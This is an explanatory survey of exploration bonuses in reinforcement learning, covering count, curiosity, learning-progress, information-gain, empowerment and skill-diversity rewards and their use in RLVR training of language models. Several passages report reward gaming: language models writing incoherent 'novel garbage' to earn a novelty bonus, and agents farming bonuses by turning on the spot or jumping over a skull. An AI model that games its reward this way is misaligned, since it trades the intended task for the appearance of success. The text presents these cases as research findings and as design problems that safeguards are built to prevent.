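The RND bonus can also fail to fade when it should. The target network gives the same output for the same picture, which was meant to protect RND from the noisy TV. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, tested this in a maze where the agent could watch fresh white noise at any time. RND did worse than an agent with no bonus. Each noise image is rare in the sense that the predictor has never seen it before. They added a memory of past prediction errors, wiped part of it after each episode, and rewarded only unfamiliar kinds of error. This improved RND's result by about 25 per cent and put it slightly ahead of the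 agent without a bonus, at 0.90 against 0.85.

Agents can also fail to return to promising places. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, distinguish two ways this happens. In detachment, an agent explores part of a corridor, uses up the bonus there and then moves to another corridor. The far end of the first is still unexplored, but the stretch leading to it no longer earns a bonus, and the agent's policy has since changed. In derailment, the agent tries to return, but its own random actions knock it off course. If 5 per cent of its actions are random and the route requires 100 exact steps, it completes the route without a random action about 0.6 per cent of the time.

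Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and a way back to each. It picks a place, returns there without exploring on the way, often by reloading a saved state of the game, and then starts to explore. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) describes how Go-Explore afterwards turns the best runs it found into a robust policy by imitation. The method beat earlier results on all the Atari games that are hard to explore. It still needs a rule for what counts as the same place, and it groups screens that look alike when shrunk to a coarse picture.

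Dangerous situations are also rare, because an agent that has learned to survive spends little time near danger. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge and labelled 21 of its spikes. Eight came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four when it lost a life. They also saw agents that had run out of reachable rewards jump back and forth over a rolling skull. The bonus in effect rewarded this behaviour, even if the designer wanted the agent to search the level.

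### How training narrows a language model's answers

Language models face the sparse-reward problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains them on questions with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If every solution in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem until it happens to produce a correct solution.

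Researchers measure how widely a model searches with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model can try to solve each problem with either algebra or a diagram. Algebra works on 60 per cent of the problems and diagrams work on the other 40 per cent. A model that picks each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent. Training rewards algebra more often because it works more often. Once the model picks algebra 90 per cent of the time, its pass@1 has risen to 58 per cent, but its pass@10 has fallen to 86 per cent.

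Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models when k was small, but worse when k was large. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 per cent higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for 24 out of 25.

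Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved that the trade-off is unavoidable under certain assumptions. If every strategy is the only one that solves some problems, as in the example above, any change that raises pass@1 must make the model worse at some problem. If the loss falls on the hardest problems, the base model eventually overtakes the trained one. The trade-off is avoidable if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because the model can then concentrate on it and lose nothing.

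As training makes a model more certain about the problems it can solve, it can also make the model's answers to other problems less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared all the solutions a model wrote during training with an equal number from its base model, on the same training problems. The model in training solved problems faster at first but ended up having solved fewer than the base model. It also tried fewer different answers than the base model on problems it had not yet solved, even though those problems gave it nothing to learn from.

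### Counting a language model's answers

Song and colleagues' remedy is to count how many times the model has given each final answer to a question. If it has given an answer N times, the bonus for that answer is 1/√N. Final answers are easy to compare because a program can check whether two are mathematically equal, and the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

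The plain bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve their test results. Song and colleagues suspect this is because the models kept returning to wrong answers. One check is enough to show that an answer is wrong, yet the bonus is still 0.1 the hundredth time a model gives it. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive the first three times an answer appears, zero the fourth time and negative after that. In another version, they ignored history and penalized answers that appeared more than once in the same group.

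The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 3,840 problems of medium difficulty. The figures are percentages, averaged over four sets of competition problems and three training runs.

| Reward during training | pass@1, best checkpoint | pass@32, best checkpoint | pass@1, end of training | pass@32, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 21.8 | 47.4 | 19.6 | 36.2 |
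| With count bonus | 21.4 | 47.3 | 20.8 | 38.8 |
| With count bonus minus a constant | 24.3 | 44.8 | 24.2 | 39.3 |
| With penalty for repeats in a group | 22.9 | 46.9 | 22.7 | 41.0 |

The count bonus minus a constant gave the best single attempts, and the penalty for repeats preserved the most variety. The two aims can conflict. A model could maximize a historical count bonus by giving the same rare answer in every attempt, which explores during training but leaves no variety within a group. It could also avoid the penalty for repeats if it kept cycling through the same eight answers. All of the bonuses slowed the decline in pass@32 during training, but none stopped it.

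### Novelty in a model's internal states

Most tasks don't end in a short answer that a program can compare. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead compare solutions by the model's own hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They average these over a solution to get a vector h, and calculate the bonus as

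hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

where Σ is built from the vectors of the solutions it is compared with, plus a small constant λ that keeps the calculation stable. If N earlier solutions all had the same vector of length 1, another one like them would score 1/(N + λ). This is a kind of count in which similar solutions are partly the same. During training, Tuyls and colleagues compare each solution only with the others in its group, itself included, so the bonus starts afresh every time, much like the episodic part of Never Give Up. Eight nearly identical solutions would score about 1/8 each, and eight unrelated ones close to 1.

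They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. It did as well with 80 attempts as the same model trained by plain GRPO did with 256. It also kept up with the base model when both had many attempts, while the model trained by plain GRPO fell behind.

The method relies on hidden states that capture meaningful differences. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to pick varied solutions from a large pool. With strong models, this nearly always found a correct solution in fewer checks than random picking, but with the weakest model, which has half a billion parameters, it did no better or did worse. The advantage also disappeared when they made the model's word choices much more random. They suspect that incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states but is no more likely to contain the right answer.

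### When the bonus harms the model

Punjwani and Goldblum applied RND to the hidden states of three small language models. When wrong solutions could also earn the RND bonus, training became unstable, because a model could raise its reward by writing incoherent text, which they call "novel garbage". They then gave the bonus only to correct solutions, so that no wrong solution could earn more than a correct one.

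Even with this safeguard, the bonus did not help when they added it directly to the reward. The table shows their results for Qwen3-1.7B as percentages, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO that lets unlikely words gain probability faster.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
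| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| Separate explorer and student | 51.8 | 83.0 |

The bonus did make the model's solutions more varied, both in wording and in final answers. But a model can reword one argument in many ways without getting any closer to solving a new problem. The model trained with the bonus also did slightly worse than the base model on tests outside mathematics, such as general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum's explanation is that the reward checks only mathematics, so training has no way to notice or repair damage elsewhere. (At 64 attempts, plain DAPO was still ahead of the base model, so the reversal that Yue and colleagues describe had not happened here.)

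The last row of the table shows their remedy, which separates the two jobs as Go-Explore does. Explorer models train with the novelty bonus. The researchers select the explorers' solutions that are correct, finish within a length limit and do not loop, then keep the shortest one for each problem. A student model learns from these solutions, then trains for correctness alone. The next round's explorers start from that student. The whole procedure used the same number of reinforcement-learning updates as the plain DAPO run.

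In a single round, two other novelty measures, one of them adapted from Tuyls and colleagues, gave results within 1.6 points of RND's and still beat DAPO. In these experiments, which model received the bonus mattered more than how the researchers calculated it. Filtering was also essential, because a student that learned from unfiltered solutions scored slightly below DAPO on AIME 2024.

A strong enough bonus also makes the explorers' output worse. With a weight of 2, four times the usual setting, an explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers to each AIME 2024 problem, compared with 8.9 for the base model. Each problem has only one right answer, so more than 22 were wrong on average, even though the bonus had rewarded only correct solutions. The student trained on that explorer's solutions gave fewer different answers than the base model.

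Other groups use similar safeguards. *ExTra* (2026) also restricts the bonus to correct solutions, and compares each one with a memory of earlier responses to the same question. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct solutions that are improbable under a frozen copy of the starting model, because the current model's probabilities would shift during training. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and uses pseudo-counts to choose which of the model's attempts to train on, preferring those that pass through less explored decisions. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sets of solutions for both accuracy and variety, and reports higher pass@k.

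A bonus may also be unnecessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions by searching for documents. In one version, the model earned an extra 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found. Training with this bonus extended the range of questions the model could answer, but training on the task reward alone extended it further. The comparison is weak because a hardware problem stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. The base model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per question, so the bonus had little to add.

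Several designers have tried to block exploits in advance. Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the training update, so that the bonus can change only the reasoning before it. Otherwise the model could learn to put an unusual number at the end of an unchanged argument. They also switch the bonus off when every solution in a group is correct. All the solutions then earn the same reward for correctness, so the bonus would be GRPO's only training signal, and once the right answer had become common, the bonus would train the model to avoid that answer.

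*CDE* (2025) caps its bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward to keep the model from sacrificing quality for novelty. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only above a quality threshold. It also penalizes excessive length, answers in the wrong language and broken formatting, which are all ways of looking different that its designers anticipated.

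## Rewards for surprise and for learning

A count bonus falls with every visit, whether or not the agent has learned anything there. To tie the bonus to learning, designers train a second program, called the predictor, to forecast what the agent will observe next, and base the reward on the predictor's errors. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for these errors. In another paper that year, he proposed rewarding it for the reduction in these errors instead. Researchers still build on both rules, which lead to very different behaviour when part of the environment is random.

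### Prediction error as a reward

At each step, the predictor uses the current observation and the agent's action to predict the next observation. The agent's reward is the distance between the prediction and the actual next observation. The predictor then trains on the result, so familiar places soon yield little reward and the agent has to move on to get more.

How well a reward for prediction error works depends a lot on what the predictor has to forecast. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No predictor can forecast where every leaf will be, so a reward for errors in predicting the raw image would keep the agent at the tree, although the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the predictor to forecast only what the agent controls and what can affect it,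 such as a car driven by someone else.

Their method, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), trains three neural networks together:

1. The encoder turns each observation s_t into a list of numbers, φ(s_t), called its features.
2. The inverse model receives φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}) and guesses which action the agent took in between. Training adjusts the encoder to improve this guess.
3. The forward model receives φ(s_t) and the action a_t, and outputs a forecast of the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}).

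The reward is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

r_t = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

A leaf's position does not help the inverse model predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training does not push the encoder to represent it.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. When agents started farthest from the vest, about 350 steps by the best route, ICM achieved a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, though each method had only three runs. Agents with no bonus, or with a bonus for errors in predicting the raw picture, never succeeded from there. From a closer starting point, ICM still achieved a perfect score when white noise covered 40 per cent of the agent's view. The raw-picture bonus did much worse with the noise, although it had worked from that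 point without it.

### Playing games without the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

Agents using features from an inverse model collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents using features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70 per cent. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, where the predictor's errors were already small. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit left a more complicated pattern of bricks, so seeking prediction errors also earned points.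 An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

Doing better than random play is a low bar, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than that. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and points tend to go together. If they are right, the results reflect how people design games as much as how well the reward works, and are weak evidence of how it would work in environments that weren't designed for players.

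### A television with a remote control

If what happens next is random, even a perfect predictor makes errors. Suppose the agent's reward is surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With a perfect predictor, the average reward then equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random, which is known as the noisy TV problem.

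Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they tested for it in a maze with nine rooms and a task reward only at the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while those with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some runs still ended with the agent reaching the goal consistently.

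Features limited to what the agent can affect do not solve this problem, because the agent now causes the noise. The inverse model needs information about what is on the screen to recognize the action that changes the channel. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the effect on exploration in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and gave the agent an extra control that replaced its observation with random numbers. An agent using inverse-model features visited 90.9 per cent of the bins without that control and 12.8 per cent with it.

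An agent can also get stuck without a television. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, studied MiniGrid tasks in which rooms form a chain and the agent sees only the area in front of it. When it turns, it sees tiles that were not in its previous view. The predictor cannot forecast these tiles however long it trains, so the agent can keep earning the reward by turning on the spot. The inverse model makes this worse because the layout of visible tiles is a good clue that the agent has turned, so the encoder keeps that layout among its features. ICM clearly helped with three or four rooms, but with six it was barely better than no bonus.

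One repair is to estimate the noise and subtract it. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a predictor to output both a forecast and an estimate of the variance around it. The agent's reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the estimated variance. On a noisy television, the error and the variance are both large, so the two terms roughly cancel. In MiniGrid worlds with four and six rooms and a television that the agent could trigger, this reward kept the agent exploring, while a reward for error alone did not. However, the noise still attracts the agent until the predictor has learned how large the noise is.

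### Paying for the fall in error

Schmidhuber's second rule compares the predictor's error before and after it trains on what the agent has just seen:

reward = error before training − error after training

Noise should earn no reward under this rule, because training cannot make it predictable. But it may still earn some, depending on how the designer measures prediction error.

Suppose the robot can watch three screens made of black and white pixels. The still screen shows a picture the predictor has already learned. The random screen shows new random pixels at every viewing. The learnable screen repeats a short film new to the predictor. For each pixel, the predictor outputs a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), starting at 0.5 for anything unfamiliar. After each viewing, it moves that number a tenth of the way towards the pixel's actual value. The error is the average gap between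 these numbers and the actual values. Each cell below gives the average reward at the 1st, 10th and 50th viewing.

| Rule | Still screen | Random screen | Learnable screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.003 |
| Fall in error on the pictures just seen | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.019, 0.0003 |
| Fall in error from one viewing to the next | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.019, 0.0003 |
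| Error minus the error that training cannot remove | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.003 |

The second rule rewards noise because it tests the predictor on the same pixels the predictor has just trained on. If the predictor outputs 0.5 for a random pixel that turns out white, training moves its output to 0.55, and its error on that pixel falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The agent receives a reward of 0.05 for this drop, even though the predictor has learned nothing about the next random pixel. The reward from the learnable screen soon falls below 0.05, so the agent goes back to the random screen.

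Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, found this weakness in an experiment. Their agent moved around a 30-by-30 grid, starting on the boundary between two halves. Each cell in the learnable half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, while cells in the other half showed new random pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the predictor's error on the learnable half. The table gives averages over five runs, with the share of time the agent spent in the learnable half late in training.

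| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Rewarding the one-step fall in error, the second rule in the screen example, did worse on average than moving at random, though the individual runs overlapped. The layout favoured random movement because it had no walls and the learnable half was next to the start. Bhaskara and Wang expect random movement to do far worse in a maze. They attribute the poor result for visit counts to the time the agent spent on noisy cells. But that agent spent more time in the learnable half than the random one did, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

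Their reward is the last rule in the screen example, with an estimate in place of the true noise. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how large the error will be just after the predictor trains on a given cell. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. The critic needs to learn only how hard a cell is to predict, not what it shows. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5 per cent of the true value after 400 steps. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning there, which gives the critic more data and corrects the mistake. The same process could remove the reward for a pattern that the predictor learns very slowly, because the predictor's error on it hardly changes from one update to the next.

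Bhaskara and Wang derive this reward from the broader aim of reducing the predictor's error on everything the agent has seen. They add up the changes in error that each update causes on every past observation, without discounting later changes. Most terms cancel in pairs, leaving for each visit the error at that time minus the error at the end of training. Replacing that final error with zero gives Schmidhuber's first rule, and replacing it with the error after one update gives his second.

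### Steadier measures of progress

Hou and colleagues kept the fall in error but changed how they measure it. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), a second network learns what error the previous version of the predictor tends to make after a given observation and action. The reward is

expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version.

The two are equal on average when the input is noise, as in the third rule for the screens. Under simplifying assumptions, this reward is provably zero exactly when the predictor has gained no information. Comparing the errors of two individual versions lacks this guarantee and can give a negative reward even when the predictor has learned something.

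In a maze with 2,176 positions, LPM reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, the best result in each case among the methods compared. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did best, reaching 1,276. The trade-off is clearer in MountainCar. Without noise, LPM's coverage was 76.5 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for a reward based on disagreement among several predictors. When the agent could trigger noise, LPM's coverage fell to 67.0 per cent and the disagreement reward's fell to 61.0 per cent. On three Atari games, each tested with and without added noise, LPM led in four of the six comparisons.

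Blad and colleagues measure learning progress using the predictor's gradients. An observation's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would change the network's weights. Their reward is high when this gradient is large in the same weights that recent training has been changing consistently. Gradients from noise point in inconsistent directions and cancel out over time. In the six-room MiniGrid task, replacing ICM's prediction error with this measure let the agent solve the task again. In a simpler test with images and random labels, the method avoided spending extra time on the noisiest images but learned no faster than choosing images evenly. Measuring the fall in error directly also resisted the noise in that test but led to slower learning.

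Schmidhuber later described progress in terms of compression. The agent keeps a record of its history, and its reward is the rate at which a better model lets it shorten that record. A thousand random bits usually can't be shortened. If the bits repeat a ten-bit pattern a hundred times, an agent that notices this can store the pattern and the number of repeats, which saves more than 900 bits and earns a reward once. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four ingredients in this tradition: a model that predicts the environment, updates to the model from current experience, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen with that reward in view. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error lack the third ingredient.

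### Information gain

Information gain measures what the agent has learned by how much its beliefs change. Let θ stand for the facts about the environment that the agent does not know, and h for its history so far. The agent gives each possible θ a probability, p(θ | h), and revises it after a new observation s. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old:

information gain = Σ_θ p(θ | h, s) × log₂ [p(θ | h, s) ÷ p(θ | h)]

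Suppose the robot flips a switch that is equally likely to control any of eight lamps. One lamp comes on, and the probability that the switch controls it rises from 1/8 to 1. The gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Flipping the same switch again gains nothing, because that probability is already 1.

Information gain is also the part of surprise that noise does not account for. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) show that, for a predictor that updates its beliefs correctly,

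average surprise = information gain + entropy of the noise.

All 3 bits of surprise from the switch are information gain. A lamp that comes on at random half the time gives 1 bit of surprise at every try and no information gain. After four tries, the lamp has given a surprise-seeking agent more reward than the switch ever will.

This reward is hard to compute. A robot can list eight lamps, but nobody can list every way the world might work and update the probability of each. A common substitute is to train several predictors on the same data, starting from different random weights, and reward the agent for their disagreement. The predictors disagree where data is scarce. On noise, they all come to predict the same average, so the disagreement disappears even though their prediction errors remain.

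#### Counting each discovery once

Many agents choose actions by imagining several steps ahead. If a reward scores each imagined step separately, a plan to flip the same unknown switch twice appears to be worth 6 bits. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, use the chain rule for information to avoid this. With D for the agent's stored experience and s₁ to s_T for the steps of the plan, the total gain is

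I(θ; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σ_t I(θ; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, D).

Each step counts only for what earlier steps would not have revealed, so the second flip adds nothing. Joseph and colleagues estimate this with five predictors. They compare the pattern of disagreement at each step with those at earlier steps and subtract the overlap. They then add an estimate of the noise level and take the logarithm, which makes small disagreements count for little.

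The researchers tested this reward, conditional information gain, on twelve tasks, five of which included noise that the agent could trigger. In two noisy MiniGrid tasks, the "drop" action randomly recoloured the floor. In a third, it changed the colour of an orb. The action did nothing else, so an agent could produce endless surprises without making progress. The agents received no task reward, and the researchers counted how often they completed the task anyway.

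RND, ICM and three other methods fell to almost no successes on all three noisy tasks. Conditional information gain and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards disagreement at each step separately, kept succeeding, and conditional information gain did better on every task. On a MiniGrid task with seven rooms and no noise, conditional information gain had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. However, on a maze with blocked doors, a reward for varied states did about twice as well as conditional information gain, but only when no noise was available. The agents planned only about 15 steps ahead, and the computation grows with the cube of that number, so long plans may require too much computation.

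#### Learning without changing the weights

Measuring learning progress usually means retraining the predictor repeatedly. Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this with in-context learning, in which a sequence model makes better predictions as it receives more examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. They trained such a model on many environments in advance. The reward for an observation is how much better the model predicts the rest of the episode with that observation in its input than with it masked.

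In general, this works only approximately. Seeing where a ball is now helps to predict where it will be a moment later, even if the agent already understands how balls move, so the reward includes more than information about how the world works. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals information gain, on average, in every environment. But in experiments where the result of each trial depends on the action and not on the previous result, the reward approaches information gain as the number of later trials grows.

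They tested three settings of this kind. In Mastermind, a player works out a hidden code of coloured pegs from feedback on guesses. Rewards for surprise and for better predictions both worked well in the ordinary game. In a noisy version, the game replaced every peg of one colour in a guess with a random colour before giving feedback. An agent rewarded for surprise then did worse than random guessing, while agents rewarded for better predictions still did well. The results were similar for Alchemy, a game about discovering how potions change stones, and for estimating an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than in others.

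### How long the reward lasts

A reward for learning ends when the agent has learned everything it can. On the learnable screen, the total fall in error cannot exceed the starting error of 0.5. Information gain has a similar limit. If the robot knows that each of the eight switches has its own lamp, there are 8! = 40,320 possible wirings, and finding the right one gives a total of log₂ 40,320, or 15.3 bits. This limit suits a designer who wants a survey of the room, but one who wants the agent to keep producing new things needs an environment where there is always more to learn.

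The reward can also run out much too early. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using curiosity alone, then placed it in the third level. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more training on the curiosity reward in that level, it covered only 98. The agent had reached a point it could not get past, with most of the level still unexplored. It had already learned to predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually deteriorated.

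Hou and colleagues saw a better outcome in Montezuma's Revenge. The LPM reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new part of the game. The designer therefore cannot tell from a low reward alone whether the agent has finished or is stuck.

Sometimes the predictor limits how well a reward for learning works. Blad and colleagues note that a network's error can stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly. A reward for reducing error is zero while the error is level, so the agent may leave just before the error drops. Their own measure is meant to detect changes that have not yet reduced the error, but their experiments did not include such a case, and in practice using the measure delayed material that the network was learning slowly. For in-context learning, Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a sequence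 model can take in only so much input and that its predictions improve less and less as the input grows, so the reward may fade while there is still plenty to learn.

Forgetting has the opposite effect. When a neural network trains on new material, it can get worse at what it learned before. If the robot's predictor learns a second film and its error on the first climbs back to 0.3, the robot can earn up to another 0.3 by rewatching the first. If the predictor is too small to remember both films, the robot could keep switching between them forever. The one-step rule allows this because it compares errors only just before and just after an update, and subtracts nothing for what the predictor forgot between visits. Bhaskara and Wang criticize both of Schmidhuber's rules for ignoring earlier observations, but their own method would also reward the agent again for a forgotten cell, since the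 predictor's error there would be above the critic's estimate. Rewarding some repetition may be worthwhile if the designer wants the predictor to keep what it has learned.

Even a perfect measure of learning does not separate important facts from trivial ones. Suppose the robot finds a telephone directory of random seven-digit numbers. The numbers never change, so the robot can learn them all, and it receives a reward of log₂ 10⁷, or 23.3 bits, for each. Learning one telephone number is therefore rewarded more than learning the wiring of the whole room. A long directory could occupy the robot for years without teaching it anything that helps with the lamps.

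Blad and colleagues tested something like this. They gave images arbitrary but permanent labels, so that a picture of a cat might always count as a dog, and the network could learn many of these labels only by memorizing them. Their reward still directed training towards these images. They accept that it does not distinguish useful learning from memorization, and regard this as a consequence of rewarding learning itself.

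Information gain lets the designer exclude the directory. If θ includes only the wiring, the robot earns no reward for learning telephone numbers. But the designer then has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the robot earns nothing for discovering an important fact that the designer left out.

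## Whether the best policy under each reward gathers information

When an agent trained on an exploration reward learns little, the problem may be the reward, the predictor or the training algorithm. One way to isolate the reward is to assume that training succeeds completely, then ask how much information the best policy gathers about its world. Viteri and colleagues did this for several of the rewards described so far, and for three others that encourage control or variety.

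### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a reward for having options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) had defined it in an earlier paper, also called *Empowerment*, as the most information an agent could send to its own sensors by acting:

empowerment = max I(A; S_{t+n})

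Here A is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S_{t+n} is what it senses after the last action. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits learned about one quantity by observing the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose A.

If every action has a single possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. An agent on an open grid that can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring tiles has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At a dead end it can only stay put or go back, which gives 1 bit. If nothing the agent does affects what it senses, its empowerment is zero, so the reward discourages it from getting stuck.

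An agent's empowerment depends on the options it has, whether or not it knows about them. The robot's eight switches can light eight different lamps however the room is wired, so its empowerment over the lamps is 3 bits before it touches a switch. If the robot instead estimates its empowerment from its own beliefs, the estimate starts at 0, because every switch seems equally likely to light every lamp, and rises to 3 bits as the robot learns the wiring. That could give the robot a reason to experiment, but only with things it can control.

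Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed for exploring. It picks out good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings work, and they recommend it as a complement to curiosity. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) likewise treats curiosity and empowerment as separate drives that an agent has to balance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on the agent, which empowerment leaves out. Together, the two account for all the information that passes between an agent and its environment.

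### Skill diversity

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, reward an agent for having many distinguishable ways of behaving. Their method, DIAYN, draws a random label z at the start of each episode, and the agent's policy depends on both the label and the state. They call the policy for a given label a skill. A second network, the discriminator, guesses the label from the current state s, and the agent's reward is

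log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely labels and logarithms to base 2, the reward is 3 when the discriminator is certain of the true label and 0 when it has no idea. DIAYN also encourages random actions, so the full objective is

I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z),

the mutual information between state and label plus the entropy of the actions once both are known.

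Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop, jump and do flips without any task reward. Some of their skills solved standard benchmark tasks.

But skills can be easy to tell apart without covering much ground. In a corridor of 100 tiles, two skills that stand at opposite ends give a mutual information of 1 bit, and so do two skills that each patrol a different half. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes the same criticism of mutual information, and *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) reports that existing methods of this type covered the state space poorly. The entropy term in DIAYN is meant to improve coverage. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that on a grid, the best set of skills divides the tiles equally, with each skill spreading its time evenly over its share. Training does not always find such a set. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni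 (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that DIAYN did not help exploration in MiniGrid, because it favoured states that were easy to distinguish over even coverage.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should keep its future as varied as possible. Their maximum occupancy principle (MOP) maximizes the average of

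Σ_t γᵗ × [α × H(A | s_t) + β × H(S′ | s_t, a_t)],

where the first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are and the second how unpredictable the next state is. The weights α and β set how much each counts.

A MOP agent cannot act once it is dead, so it tries to stay alive without any reward for survival. In a world of four rooms, where moving used up energy and each room had some food, a MOP agent with β = 0 built up its energy and travelled through all four. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time. In another test, a simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The MOP mouse lured the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. Maximizing empowerment produced less varied behaviour than MOP. In the four rooms, an agent that did this went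 back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

When β is above 0, the agent is rewarded for unpredictability itself. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random regardless of the action it chose. Agents were drawn to this room when β was larger, but stayed away when the discount factor was higher, because they could not reliably find food from there.

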